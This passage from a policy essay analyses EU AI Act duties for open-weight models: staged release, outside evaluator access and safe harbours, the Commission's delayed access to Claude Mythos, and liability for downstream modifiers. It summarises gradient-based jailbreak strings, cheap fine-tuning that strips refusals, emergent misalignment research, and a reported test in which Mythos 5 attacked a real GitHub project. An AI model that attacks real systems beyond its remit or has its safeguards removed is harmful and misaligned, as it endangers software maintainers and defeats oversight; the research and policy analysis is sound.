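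IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that the company published the weights about two weeks later. According to Tse and colleagues, vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then access widened, and the company released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Their source is a statement that Z.AI posted on 14 August, before the weights were released, so it is evidence of what the company planned, but not of what the evaluations found or whether the hardening worked.

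Two weeks is also only about ten working days, half of what the Code considers appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk, although Z.AI may have done much of the testing before the launch. Announcing the date in advance also made the later stages look more like a schedule than a decision that the evaluations could change.

The delay may have done little to help people who maintain vulnerable software. Z.AI said it had worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. According to My Big Plunge, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them by the launch and was keeping the rest confidential while it informed the projects. Security researchers commonly give software makers 90 days to fix a flaw before disclosing it. Unless the maintainers worked unusually fast, many of these flaws were probably still unfixed when anyone could download a model that might find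 them.

IlSoftware.it reports that Z.AI kept one form of control by requiring certain companies that offer the model as a hosted service to pass its security review if their revenue exceeds a set amount. Reviewing large hosts is sensible because they can run filters and close accounts. The review does not cover people who run the model privately, although at about 744 billion parameters the model is too large for ordinary computers. If the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, Z.AI might also lose the open-source exemption, because the review requirement depends on the size of the host's business.

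GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters per token, so by the usual estimate it would reach that threshold at about 42 trillion training tokens. If it is above the threshold, Z.AI would have to give the AI Office a full account of the evaluations behind its decision.

### Irreversible release

The main argument for restraint is that a developer can correct the mistake of withholding a safe model, but not the mistake of publishing a dangerous one. If it publishes the safe model a month late, the world loses a month of benefits. Özcan and colleagues add that people may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it, so they argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is poor evidence of safety.

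Taken alone, the argument from irreversibility could justify withholding almost any model, because no test can show that a model will never cause serious harm. The month's delay can also become permanent if the developer keeps waiting for certainty. Özcan and colleagues avoid this by accepting that open access may remain right for most systems and reserving restricted channels for frontier models above defined safety thresholds. They acknowledge that some future models may never be safe to release openly, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

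Because released weights cannot be recalled, a developer has a strong reason to wait when its model is clearly more capable than anything available for download and it expects to learn something during the delay. That reason is much weaker when an equivalent model is already public.

### Does restriction move misuse elsewhere?

Against this, Gomes warns that restriction pushes people towards less supervised alternatives. He also expects it to deepen their dependence on foreign cloud companies.

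His evidence only partly supports this. Chip smuggling is a weak comparison, because weights that have never left the developer's servers must be stolen before anyone can smuggle them. Many of the AI tools that employees use against company rules are hosted, so their providers can still monitor how employees use them. He also notes that Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025. Ordinary models therefore have many substitutes, but the most capable models have few or none.

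His best example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company developed and published while working under American export controls. The company claimed the model could rival leading closed ones. If a developer withholds a model, others may therefore still publish something similar. Even so, a delay of several months could give software companies time to fix flaws and governments time to prepare.

To test the claim directly, researchers would have to track people who wanted a particular model and find out whether they gave up, used a hosted service or found a less supervised alternative. They would also have to separate ordinary users from those who intend harm.

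Gomes also makes a limited argument, objecting to restriction "without governed alternatives" rather than defending open release in general. He expects monitored cloud services with subsidised access to keep more activity where someone can audit it. These services resemble the hosted and staged options above. He prefers open weights combined with safeguards built into computer chips, but accepts that older chips without them would stay in use for years.

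He is more persuasive about whom restriction harms. He cites a 2024 study that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, just 30 of which offer the graphics processors that advanced AI needs. For a hospital or university elsewhere, using a hosted model means sending data abroad and depending on a foreign company. Withholding weights puts these institutions at a disadvantage, whether or not it leads to more misuse.

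### Whether the duties amount to a ban

Critics can argue that the Act effectively bans open release of the most capable models. A provider must mitigate systemic risks, but most effective safeguards need a server that the provider controls, and those that can be released with the weights are either removable or unproven at scale. In the cyberattack example, a company could lawfully host the model that, without safeguards, allows 70 tasks, but could not justify publishing it. As models improve, this will be true of more of them, and open developers could remain permanently behind closed ones.

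The Act does not forbid providers from publishing a model's weights. The duties in Article 55 apply whichever form of release the provider chooses. Article 53(2) withholds the open-source exemption from models with systemic risk, which would be unnecessary if nobody could lawfully release such models openly. The *Code of Practice* also provides for open releases. It allows a signatory to give outside evaluators access by publishing the weights, and it ends the duty to prevent theft once the weights are published.

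The rules can still prevent a particular release. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, a signatory that finds the risk of an open release unacceptable must withhold the weights, restrict access or add safeguards and assess the model again. The same rule applies to hosted models, but their providers have more ways to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A company that has not signed the Code is not bound by Measure 4.2 but still has a legal duty to mitigate systemic risks.

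This is therefore better described as a limit on how dangerous a model may be without its hosted safeguards. The limit affects only the few providers of systemic-risk models, and it results more from the technology than from any European hostility to openness. Tse and colleagues, three of whom work for a company that publishes its models' weights, reached the same conclusion when they set lower thresholds for open models.

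The critics have a stronger case when they complain of uncertainty. The Act does not define an acceptable level of risk, and signatories to the Code of Practice write their own criteria. A developer can complete every test, decide in good faith that its model is safe to publish, and learn only afterwards that the AI Office disagrees. An open-weight developer could not then add a filter or suspend the service, so it has good reason to discuss its criteria with the AI Office before releasing the weights.

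## Giving outside researchers access to test the model

The AI Office can question a developer's decision to publish, but most of its evidence comes from the developer. Anyone who doubts that evidence has to test the model. Whether they can depends on the Act, the Code of Practice and, for a hosted model, the company's terms of use.

### What the law gives outsiders

The AI Act gives researchers no general right to access models. It lets the Commission examine a company's model, and outside experts can take part only if the Commission appoints them.

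By contrast, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) lets outside researchers request internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A researcher who wants data, for example on what a video platform recommends to teenagers, applies to a national regulator. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, has no commercial interest in the outcome, can keep the data secure and will publish the results free of charge. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU or the measures against them. If the regulator approves, the platform must hand over the data, although it can ask for changes to protect its security or trade secrets.

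Researchers have been able to use this procedure since October 2025. The DSA also gives them access to data that is already public on a platform, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. A legal right does not guarantee that platforms will cooperate, but researchers who are refused access can complain to a regulator.

The AI Act has no procedure for researchers to apply for access to a model. A university team that wants to examine a hosted model more closely than its terms allow must ask the company, which can refuse without giving a reason. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for data about large online services, but it would rarely help because the team needs the model itself.

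Outside experts have a formal role through the scientific panel, for which the Commission set out to recruit 60 people independent of AI providers. Under Article 90, the panel can alert the AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. It can also ask the Commission to demand information from a provider. But the panel has no power of its own to enter a company or test an unreleased model.

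Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has obtained is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can fine a provider that refuses.

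Article 92 allows much deeper access to a company than the DSA does, but that access is for the Commission's investigation. An appointed expert works on the Commission's question and has to keep the company's information confidential. The article therefore doesn't help researchers who have a different question or want to publish everything.

The Commission can download the released version of an open-weight model. It would need Article 92 only for what the developer did not release, such as the training code or a version without refusal training.

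### What signatories owe outside evaluators

The Code of Practice goes further than the Act, but only for companies that sign it. Appendix 3.5, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test a systemic-risk model in addition to testing it themselves. This applies to each systemic risk, so a company cannot have outside experts test for cybersecurity risks and leave biological risks to its own staff.

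Unless its model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer", a company may skip external evaluation only if it looked for qualified evaluators early and failed to appoint any. The Code gives the example of a public call open for 20 working days. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain in its Model Report how it met the conditions. A company could still discourage applicants by offering little time or access and then report that nobody suitable came forward. The AI Office would have to detect this from the company's own account.

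Evaluators need expertise in the risk they are assessing, experience testing models and proper information security. They must also have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A firm that earns most of its income from the developer would presumably not qualify, but a single paid contract probably would not disqualify an evaluator.

The developer must give evaluators enough time, computing power and engineering help. Access may include the model's raw numerical outputs, its written reasoning and its internal activity, as well as the version with the fewest safeguards. However, the Code requires this deeper access only "as appropriate", and the developer initially decides what is appropriate. According to the European Commission, signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. The taskforce could agree on a common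 minimum level of access, but the companies discussing it would be the same ones that have to provide it.

Once a model is released, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories must publish their criteria for choosing among applicants. Of the EU's rules for AI models, this is the closest to the DSA's procedure, except that the company, rather than a regulator, selects the evaluators.

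Publishing the weights counts as one way of giving this access, but only to the published version. If the developer also has an internal version that answers every request, the most natural reading of Measure 3.5 is that evaluators should get access to that version too. Evaluators can often remove the refusals from the published version themselves, but the result could be less capable than the version the developer trained, and they might then underestimate the risk.

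The public sees much less of the results than the AI Office does. Evaluators' reports go into the Model Report for the Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The Code lets evaluators keep control over publishing their findings, but an agreement they sign to get access can still limit what they disclose.

### The case for a safe harbour

Access is of limited use if researchers can be banned or sued for testing the model. Many safety tests look like misuse. For example, a researcher testing whether a model will help with a cyberattack has to ask it for help with one.

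The number of tests makes this worse. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer in a fraction p of conversations. The probability of seeing no such answer in n independent conversations is (1 − p)^n, so a tester who wants to be 95% sure of finding at least one needs approximately:

n ≈ 3 / p

To find a fault that appears once in 10,000 conversations, a tester has to send about 30,000 prompts. A hosted service would probably close the account of someone who asked 30,000 questions about pathogens, and a well-designed abuse filter should do so.

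In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that companies' terms of use and their enforcement discourage good-faith safety research. They asked companies to commit to a legal safe harbour, which would protect researchers from being sued if they followed accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from losing their accounts. Since companies might favour friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues suggested letting trusted universities or non-profits approve researchers, and giving anyone who lost an account an independent appeal.

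Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain access, but requiring a university's approval would keep most of them out, and a promise not to sue people who follow the rules does not protect people who break them. It is harder to decide how to treat independent testers, who have no institution behind them but have found many of the known ways around safeguards.

In their 2025 paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues extended the proposal, calling for standard reports of AI flaws, wider disclosure programmes with legal protection, and a way to pass reports to every company whose models might share the flaw. Sharing reports this way matters particularly for open-weight models, because a flaw in one published model can affect thousands of products built on it, and the person who finds it has no list of the companies that make them.

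The Code adopted much of this a few months later. Under Measure 3.5, signatories will not take "any legal or technical retaliation" against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 working days. The company can require a longer delay only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

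The Code does not provide for independent selection of researchers or appeals to an outside body. It also binds only the companies that sign it. A signatory's promise cannot stop a prosecutor from applying a national law against computer misuse, or a third party from suing over its own data. It is also unclear whether someone who tests a hosted model as an ordinary customer, without applying under the published criteria, counts as an evaluator.

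People who download a model depend on the licence instead. Apache 2.0 allows any use, so a researcher can attack the model 30,000 times on a private machine without breaking a contract or risking an account. Researchers are less protected under a licence that forbids removing safeguards, because their tests often aim to do exactly that. A developer that wants outside scrutiny could solve this by adding a sentence to the licence that permits good-faith safety research.

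The 30-day delay is also less useful for open-weight models, because a fix made in that time does not change the copies people have already downloaded.

### What each kind of access permits

"Black-box" access lets a tester only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that audits also need "white-box" access to the model's internal workings, and access to related information such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

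| Access | What the researcher can do | Research it permits | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts and read answers | Measuring abilities, biases and refusals | Why the model answers as it does |
| Fine-tuning through the company's service | Train a private copy without seeing its weights | Testing how training changes behaviour and weakens safeguards | The model's internal workings |
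| Full weights | Inspect, alter and run the model | Studying internal workings, stronger attacks, exact repetition of tests | The training data and the filters around the hosted product |
| Weights with data and training records | Trace behaviour back to training, or train again with changes | Finding out what caused an ability or a fault | How people use the model |

Access to a model's weights can help testers find attacks. For example, a tester might look for a string of 20 tokens that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to it. If the model has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible strings, far too many to try. With the weights, the tester can calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. A computer can use the gradients to identify the most promising replacements at each position and improve the string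 step by step.

Two studies of the same problem show the difference between fine-tuning access and full weights. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o, a closed model, on 6,000 examples in which the model wrote insecure code without telling the user. On a set of selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans. Fine-tuning access allowed the researchers to establish that this happened, but not to look inside GPT-4o to see how.

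Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues then studied the effect in Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they fine-tuned a copy of the model so that it often gave harmful answers, recorded the numbers passing through its layers, and compared the numbers for harmful and harmless answers. These differed in a consistent way, which can be described as a "direction" in the model's internal activity. When they removed this direction while a model was running, most of the harmful behaviour disappeared, even in versions made harmful by fine-tuning on other data. The experiment required access to the model's internal activity, which prompts and fine-tuning services don't provide. The research might eventually help developers detect the problem before users do.

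Researchers with access to a model's full weights still cannot tell which documents taught it something. They need the training data, which very few developers publish. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the data for its OLMo models. In 2025 its researchers built OLMoTrace, a tool that matches passages in a model's answers with identical text in trillions of training tokens. O'Brien and colleagues had to train their own models to find out whether filtering biology texts reduces dangerous knowledge, because they could not have learned this from any set of finished weights.

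Tse and colleagues argue that open weights also make test attacks more realistic, because testers can use the same tools as real attackers. This is true for an open-weight model, which criminals can download. For a hosted model, a test with full access to the weights measures the danger from attacks that only insiders or people who stole the weights could carry out.

### The Commission's wait for Claude Mythos

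In April 2026, Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organisations. These included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. The EU had no access, but the article also reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had evaluated the model before release.

OpenAI offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, in May. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic by then. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not speculate about whether those meetings would lead to access, and he avoided a question about whether the Commission had formally asked for it.

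The two companies made different decisions, and the Commission could not have compelled either of them to give access at that point. Its power to demand access to models began only on 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its model. On 1 June the Commission welcomed the "latest developments", according to CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*. Mediafax reported that the two sides were still discussing how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. A security agency may not want an American company to see which weaknesses it is looking for.

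StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială* reported, citing CNBC, that access also needed approval from the American government, which had at first opposed sharing the model with foreign governments. In June the United States imposed export controls on the newer Mythos 5, forcing Anthropic to suspend access. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the controls were lifted by 30 June, but access was restored only for a limited group of approved American organisations.

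ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, about five months after the first preview. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months, counting from Mythos 5's release to selected partners. ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

*Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by Business Standard, said that ENISA would get access to Mythos but not to the latest version, Mythos 5.1. The British institute, which had been among the first to test the original, did not get the latest version either, according to a person familiar with the matter. An evaluator that depends on a developer's goodwill may have to negotiate access again for every new model.

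By September the Commission had the power to demand access under Article 92, but Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", which suggests that ENISA got the model by agreement. A cybersecurity agency testing a model for its own purposes also differs from the AI Office checking whether the provider complies with the Act. When the AI Office later requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic, it asked about external evaluations, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

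ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026) reports that in October ENISA was also testing Mistral models for their ability to find, repair and exploit software flaws. The article does not name the models, and Mistral offers closed ones too. But ENISA could have started testing any Mistral model with published weights on the day of its release, without meeting anyone first.

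The Mythos episode is better evidence for giving public evaluators a prompt and enforceable right of access than for open release. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, ENISA could have tested it in April, but so could any criminal group with enough computing power. The Commission needed five months and some help from Washington to get access, so a doctoral student would have little chance of examining such a model.

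### Whether open weights make scrutiny independent

Under the Code, the developer chooses its evaluators, decides how much access is appropriate and sees their findings before the public does. Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful, and researchers who have criticised a company may doubt that it will choose them. Even a company acting in good faith will naturally prefer evaluators who are quick and easy to work with when it is under pressure to release a model.

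Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act relies heavily on industry self-regulation and that governments struggle to provide the expertise and money that oversight requires. Their paper is about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, but a small regulator has the same difficulty with any advanced model. If it cannot do all the testing itself, it needs outside researchers to help.

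Open weights let outside researchers test a model without an invitation from its developer. Tse and colleagues point out that civil society groups, regulators and companies that use a model can all look for flaws and check the developer's claims against what the model does. A researcher can choose a question that is awkward for the developer and invite others to repeat the work on the same version of the model.

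However, outside researchers may not do this work, and a model can be on Hugging Face for a year without anyone testing it properly for biological risks. Researchers tend to study popular models and interesting problems, while a careful test of whether a model helps people handle dangerous viruses needs biologists, volunteers, ethical approval and months of time. Appendix 3.5 requires the developer to arrange and resource an evaluation for each systemic risk, including evaluations that are dull or expensive.

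Large models are also expensive to run. GLM-5.3 has about 744 billion parameters, so its weights take up roughly 744 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a researcher needs at least ten of them to load the model, and more to fine-tune it. A university department that cannot afford this hardware gains little from permission to test, so public computing grants for safety research would help more than any change to a licence.

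Open weights are also of limited use for checking a product. They do not include the filters, hidden instructions, search tools and stored memories that shape what users of a hosted chatbot see. Someone studying whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves needs data on how teenagers use it, which the weights do not contain. For questions like these, a right to data like the DSA's would be more useful than open weights.

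Findings from open models may not apply to closed ones. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Andy Zou and colleagues (2023) used gradients from open models to build strings that defeated safeguards, then tried them on closed models. The strings worked on Google's PaLM 2 in 66% of cases but on Anthropic's Claude 2 in only about 2%. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code also corrupted an open Qwen model, though less than it did GPT-4o. Researchers can therefore use open models to discover problems, but not to estimate reliably how serious those problems are in another developer's model.

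Some dangers may appear only in the most capable models. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic published findings on a test in which Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project on GitHub. Anthropic had switched off the safeguards it uses for general release. Kumari reports that when Anthropic replayed the test from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with between 0% and 13% for three other models. Researchers limited to those other models could have concluded that the behaviour was rare. Anthropic cooperated in publishing this serious and unflattering finding, which shows that scrutiny by invited researchers can work.

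It worked, though, because Anthropic agreed to it. Open weights and invited evaluation compensate for different weaknesses. A company that invites researchers can give them money, unreleased versions and training records, but it can also withhold these. Open weights allow anyone to test the model, but nobody is obliged to, and they can do so only after release.

For an open-weight developer, the timing of outside evaluation matters most, because only an evaluation before publication can still change the decision to release the weights. Until then, the developer also controls who can access the model.

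A developer that plans to publish its model's weights has less reason to be cautious about sharing them with outside researchers than a company that plans to keep its model closed, which takes a real risk when it gives outsiders the full weights. If the developer intends to publish in a month, the main risk is that the weights leak before it has decided whether to go ahead. It could give several evaluators the weights and training records under security rules, let them try to remove the safeguards, and agree in advance that they may publish their findings whether or not the release happens.

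## Assigning responsibility after others modify the model

People who download a model's weights may retrain it for their own products, compress it to fit a smaller computer, or remove its refusals and post the result. The AI Act does not explain when doing this makes someone a provider. Recital 97 says only that modifying or fine-tuning an existing model may create a new one, so the European Commission set out a rule in its guidelines.

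### The one-third rule

In the European Commission's view, a downstream modifier (someone other than the original provider who alters the model) becomes the provider of the altered version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The idea comes from EU product law, which may treat an overhauled product as a new one. The Commission uses training compute as an indicator of whether a change is significant. A modifier probably becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

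If a modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the cutoff for becoming a provider is a third of the compute threshold for the model's class. This cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission made the line relative because the same amount of new data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. In the usual compute formula, 6 × P × D, ordinary fine-tuning leaves the number of parameters (P) unchanged, so a modifier who trains the model on D′ new tokens crosses the line when:

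6 × P × D′ > (6 × P × D) / 3, which simplifies to D′ > D / 3

The rule therefore asks, in effect, whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer.

| Original model | Line when the original compute is known | Tokens to reach it | Line when it is unknown | Tokens to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.2 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.4 trillion |
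| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.9 trillion | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 150 billion |

Both developers disclosed their token counts, so the higher compute thresholds apply. If DeepSeek had not disclosed its count, companies that retrain its model could have become providers by using about one thirty-third as much compute. A developer that withholds this figure therefore creates legal risk for companies that build on its model.

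If someone modifies a model enough to become the provider of the modified version, and the model is below the systemic-risk tier, their documentation has to cover only the modification. Their copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the new data. If the model is in the systemic-risk tier, they must also notify the Commission and meet the safety duties in Article 55. The Commission does not say that those safety duties are limited to the modification.

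The Commission expects few modifications to exceed the threshold for now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It does not explain what happens when several people modify a model in turn. If five companies each added a fifth of the original compute, the last version would have taken twice the original compute to train, but none of the five would have exceeded the threshold.

Companies might also plan around the one-third rule. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines ways to obey the letter of the Act while defeating its purpose. It cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. The paper came out just before the rule, but companies have the same incentive to avoid those costs under it. A company could stop training at 32% of the original compute, or split the work with a partner.

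### Removing safeguards far below the line

Suppose someone takes a 405-billion-parameter model, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens of text that teach it to answer harmful requests. The compute is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

The threshold for this model is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly 500,000 times the compute the fine-tuning would use. A single Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak speed would need about 14 hours for the fine-tuning and about 7 million hours to reach the threshold. Removing safeguards can take far fewer than ten million tokens, since researchers have done it with a few dozen examples.

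Gomes calls this a regulatory blind spot because the most dangerous modifications need so little compute. He is right about the compute indicator, but the Commission's underlying test is broader. A significant change in systemic risk is enough by itself to meet that test, and a model that has stopped refusing to help with attacks arguably presents a different risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law-firm commentary from Technology's Legal Edge, also notes that the Commission will judge significance case by case. The AI Office could therefore try to treat the person who removed the safeguards as a provider.

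It would be difficult to argue that someone who only removes a model's safeguards becomes a provider. When the Commission uses compute to identify general-purpose models, it expressly allows exceptions above and below the threshold, but it mentions none for modifiers. It would also be extreme to require a hobbyist who rented chips for an afternoon to write a safety framework, evaluate the model and report incidents across the EU. In practice, people who only remove safeguards will probably stay outside the provider rules.

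When a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through the developer's own service, the developer may be responsible for the changes as if it had made them itself. The Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who modified the model, and in this case the developer keeps the weights. The guidelines are more lenient on this point towards developers who publish their weights.

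### What the original developer has to foresee

If a modification is too small to create a new provider, the original developer remains the only provider. In paragraph 65 of its guidelines, the Commission reasons that the modifier should take on the safety duties for modifications above the threshold because the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how they will change systemic risk. This does not necessarily mean that the developer must foresee the effects of every modification below the threshold.

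Even if large modifications are unforeseeable, the wording does not imply that every small one is foreseeable. The Commission also treats only the provider's own later work as part of the same model's lifecycle, and says that different considerations apply when someone else modifies the model.

There is still good reason to accept part of the inference, because the Act and the Code of Practice already treat the removal of safeguards as a source of risk. A company that tested only the version it released could hardly claim that it didn't expect someone to remove the safeguards.

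Developers can foresee that people will remove safeguards much more easily than they can foresee everything that fine-tuning might do. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for calculating in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning might change a model's behaviour, and doubted that anyone would develop one soon. Betley and colleagues' experiment shows why this is difficult, because training GPT-4o on insecure code changed its answers on unrelated subjects.

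The most defensible reading is that a developer must assess the kinds of modification researchers already know about, and update the assessment as they discover more. A developer that had tested for the removal of refusals before release would have a good answer if the AI Office asked about a copy with its refusals removed. It would be unreasonable to expect the developer to predict the effect of every data set that somebody might train the model on.

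### Reporting incidents the developer cannot see

Providers of systemic-risk models must also track and report serious incidents. The AI Office's definition includes deaths; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, if the model led to them directly or indirectly. It also includes serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the model's parameters. For an open-weight developer, this could still cover theft of an unpublished version.

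Under the Code of Practice, a signatory has two days to send its first report when critical infrastructure is disrupted, five after a serious cybersecurity breach, ten after a death and fifteen after other serious harm. Each period starts when the signatory learns that its model was involved. After an attack, the developer of a hosted model can search its own records, but an open-weight developer depends on investigators to notice that the attacker used AI, identify the model and contact the developer.

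Suppose two models, one hosted and one open, each contribute to 100 serious incidents. The company with the hosted model might find 60 in its records. For the open model, investigators might notice the use of AI in 40 cases, identify the model in ten and tell the developer about five. The developer could fully comply by reporting those five on time. An official who compared 60 reports with five might conclude that the open model was safer, when the only difference was how many incidents each company could learn about.

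It is less certain whether the developer must report an incident involving a modified copy. The phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to cover such an incident, and signatories to the Code are expected to tell downstream modifiers how to report incidents to them. The developer has a better case for not reporting if the modifier added the dangerous ability.

Tse and colleagues describe tools that can help investigators identify a model, including watermarks in its output, fingerprints in its weights, and methods that infer which original model a modified version came from. People can defeat these methods with some effort. Tse and colleagues also consider the monitoring of released models underdeveloped, and cite Meta's safety framework as an acknowledgement of the problem. Even so, a developer could add a fingerprint before release and give the AI Office the means to check for it.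 After an attack, this could help establish which model was involved, though it would not reveal misuse as it happens.

### High-risk systems under Article 25

The Act has a separate rule for people who modify finished applications, and it does not depend on training compute. Under Article 25, someone else takes over as provider of a high-risk AI system if they put their own name on it, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

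An employer might license a general chatbot built on an open-weight model and rewrite its instructions so that it ranks job applicants. The employer then becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has done no training. The company that supplied the chatbot stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still give the employer the necessary information and reasonable technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

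A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that this definition is hard to apply to general-purpose models because they have no intended purpose. The Commission therefore could not copy Article 25 unchanged into its rules for models.

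Article 25 makes whoever chose the high-risk use responsible, usually an employer, school or hospital that the authorities can find. But it does not cover a criminal who writes malware with a model whose safeguards have been removed, because the high-risk categories are for activities such as recruitment and education. The rules for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

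### Product liability and the exclusion for free software

The AI Act lets authorities fine providers but gives injured people no right to compensation. The Commission says its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a modifier who stays below the one-third compute threshold may still have to pay for damage.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not at fault, and it expressly includes software. Individuals can claim for death, injury, damage to their property and the loss of private data. A company that loses money in a cyberattack cannot claim under it. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover models already released.

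Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. Where safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and either creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The 14 chip-hours of fine-tuning in the earlier example could meet this test. A court would first have to decide whether the one-third line counts as a threshold in safety rules. That seems unlikely, because the line comes from non-binding guidance that does not address liability.

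The word "foresee" could create a loophole. A careful developer tests what happens when people remove the safeguards, so someone who later removes them could argue that the developer foresaw the change and that it was therefore not substantial. It would be perverse for the developer's caution to protect the modifier, so a court would probably look for a way to avoid that result.

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. This protects a university or a group of volunteers, but it may not protect a company that gives away weights to attract paying customers. If a manufacturer builds a volunteer project's model into a product, the manufacturer is liable for defects in the model and the volunteers are not. The exclusion can also protect a hobbyist who publishes a stripped model under a free licence and earns nothing from it. That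 person may be outside both the provider rules and the directive, leaving victims to rely on national law.

Gomes assigns product liability to "deployers of modified models", the businesses that put those models to use. This goes further than the directive, under which a clinic that only uses a model someone else modified is not its manufacturer. Lawmakers could extend liability to such businesses, which choose how to use the model, can buy insurance and are easier to find than an anonymous modifier. But a clinic usually knows far less about the model than the developer does, and may have no way to discover the flaw that injured a patient. Gomes also accepts that liability gives commercial companies an incentive to be careful, but that it does little about non-commercial misuse.

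### A test based on changed behaviour

A different approach would be to replace the compute line with a measurement of how much the model's behaviour has changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing both versions, giving each a capability level in four broad cognitive domains, and adding up the differences:

d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

C is the original model's level in each domain, and C′ is the altered model's. If the original has levels of 5, 4, 4 and 3, and the altered model has 5, 6, 3 and 3, the distance is 0 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 3. A regulator would treat the altered model as new if the distance exceeded a threshold. The study does not suggest a threshold, because choosing one is a matter of policy.

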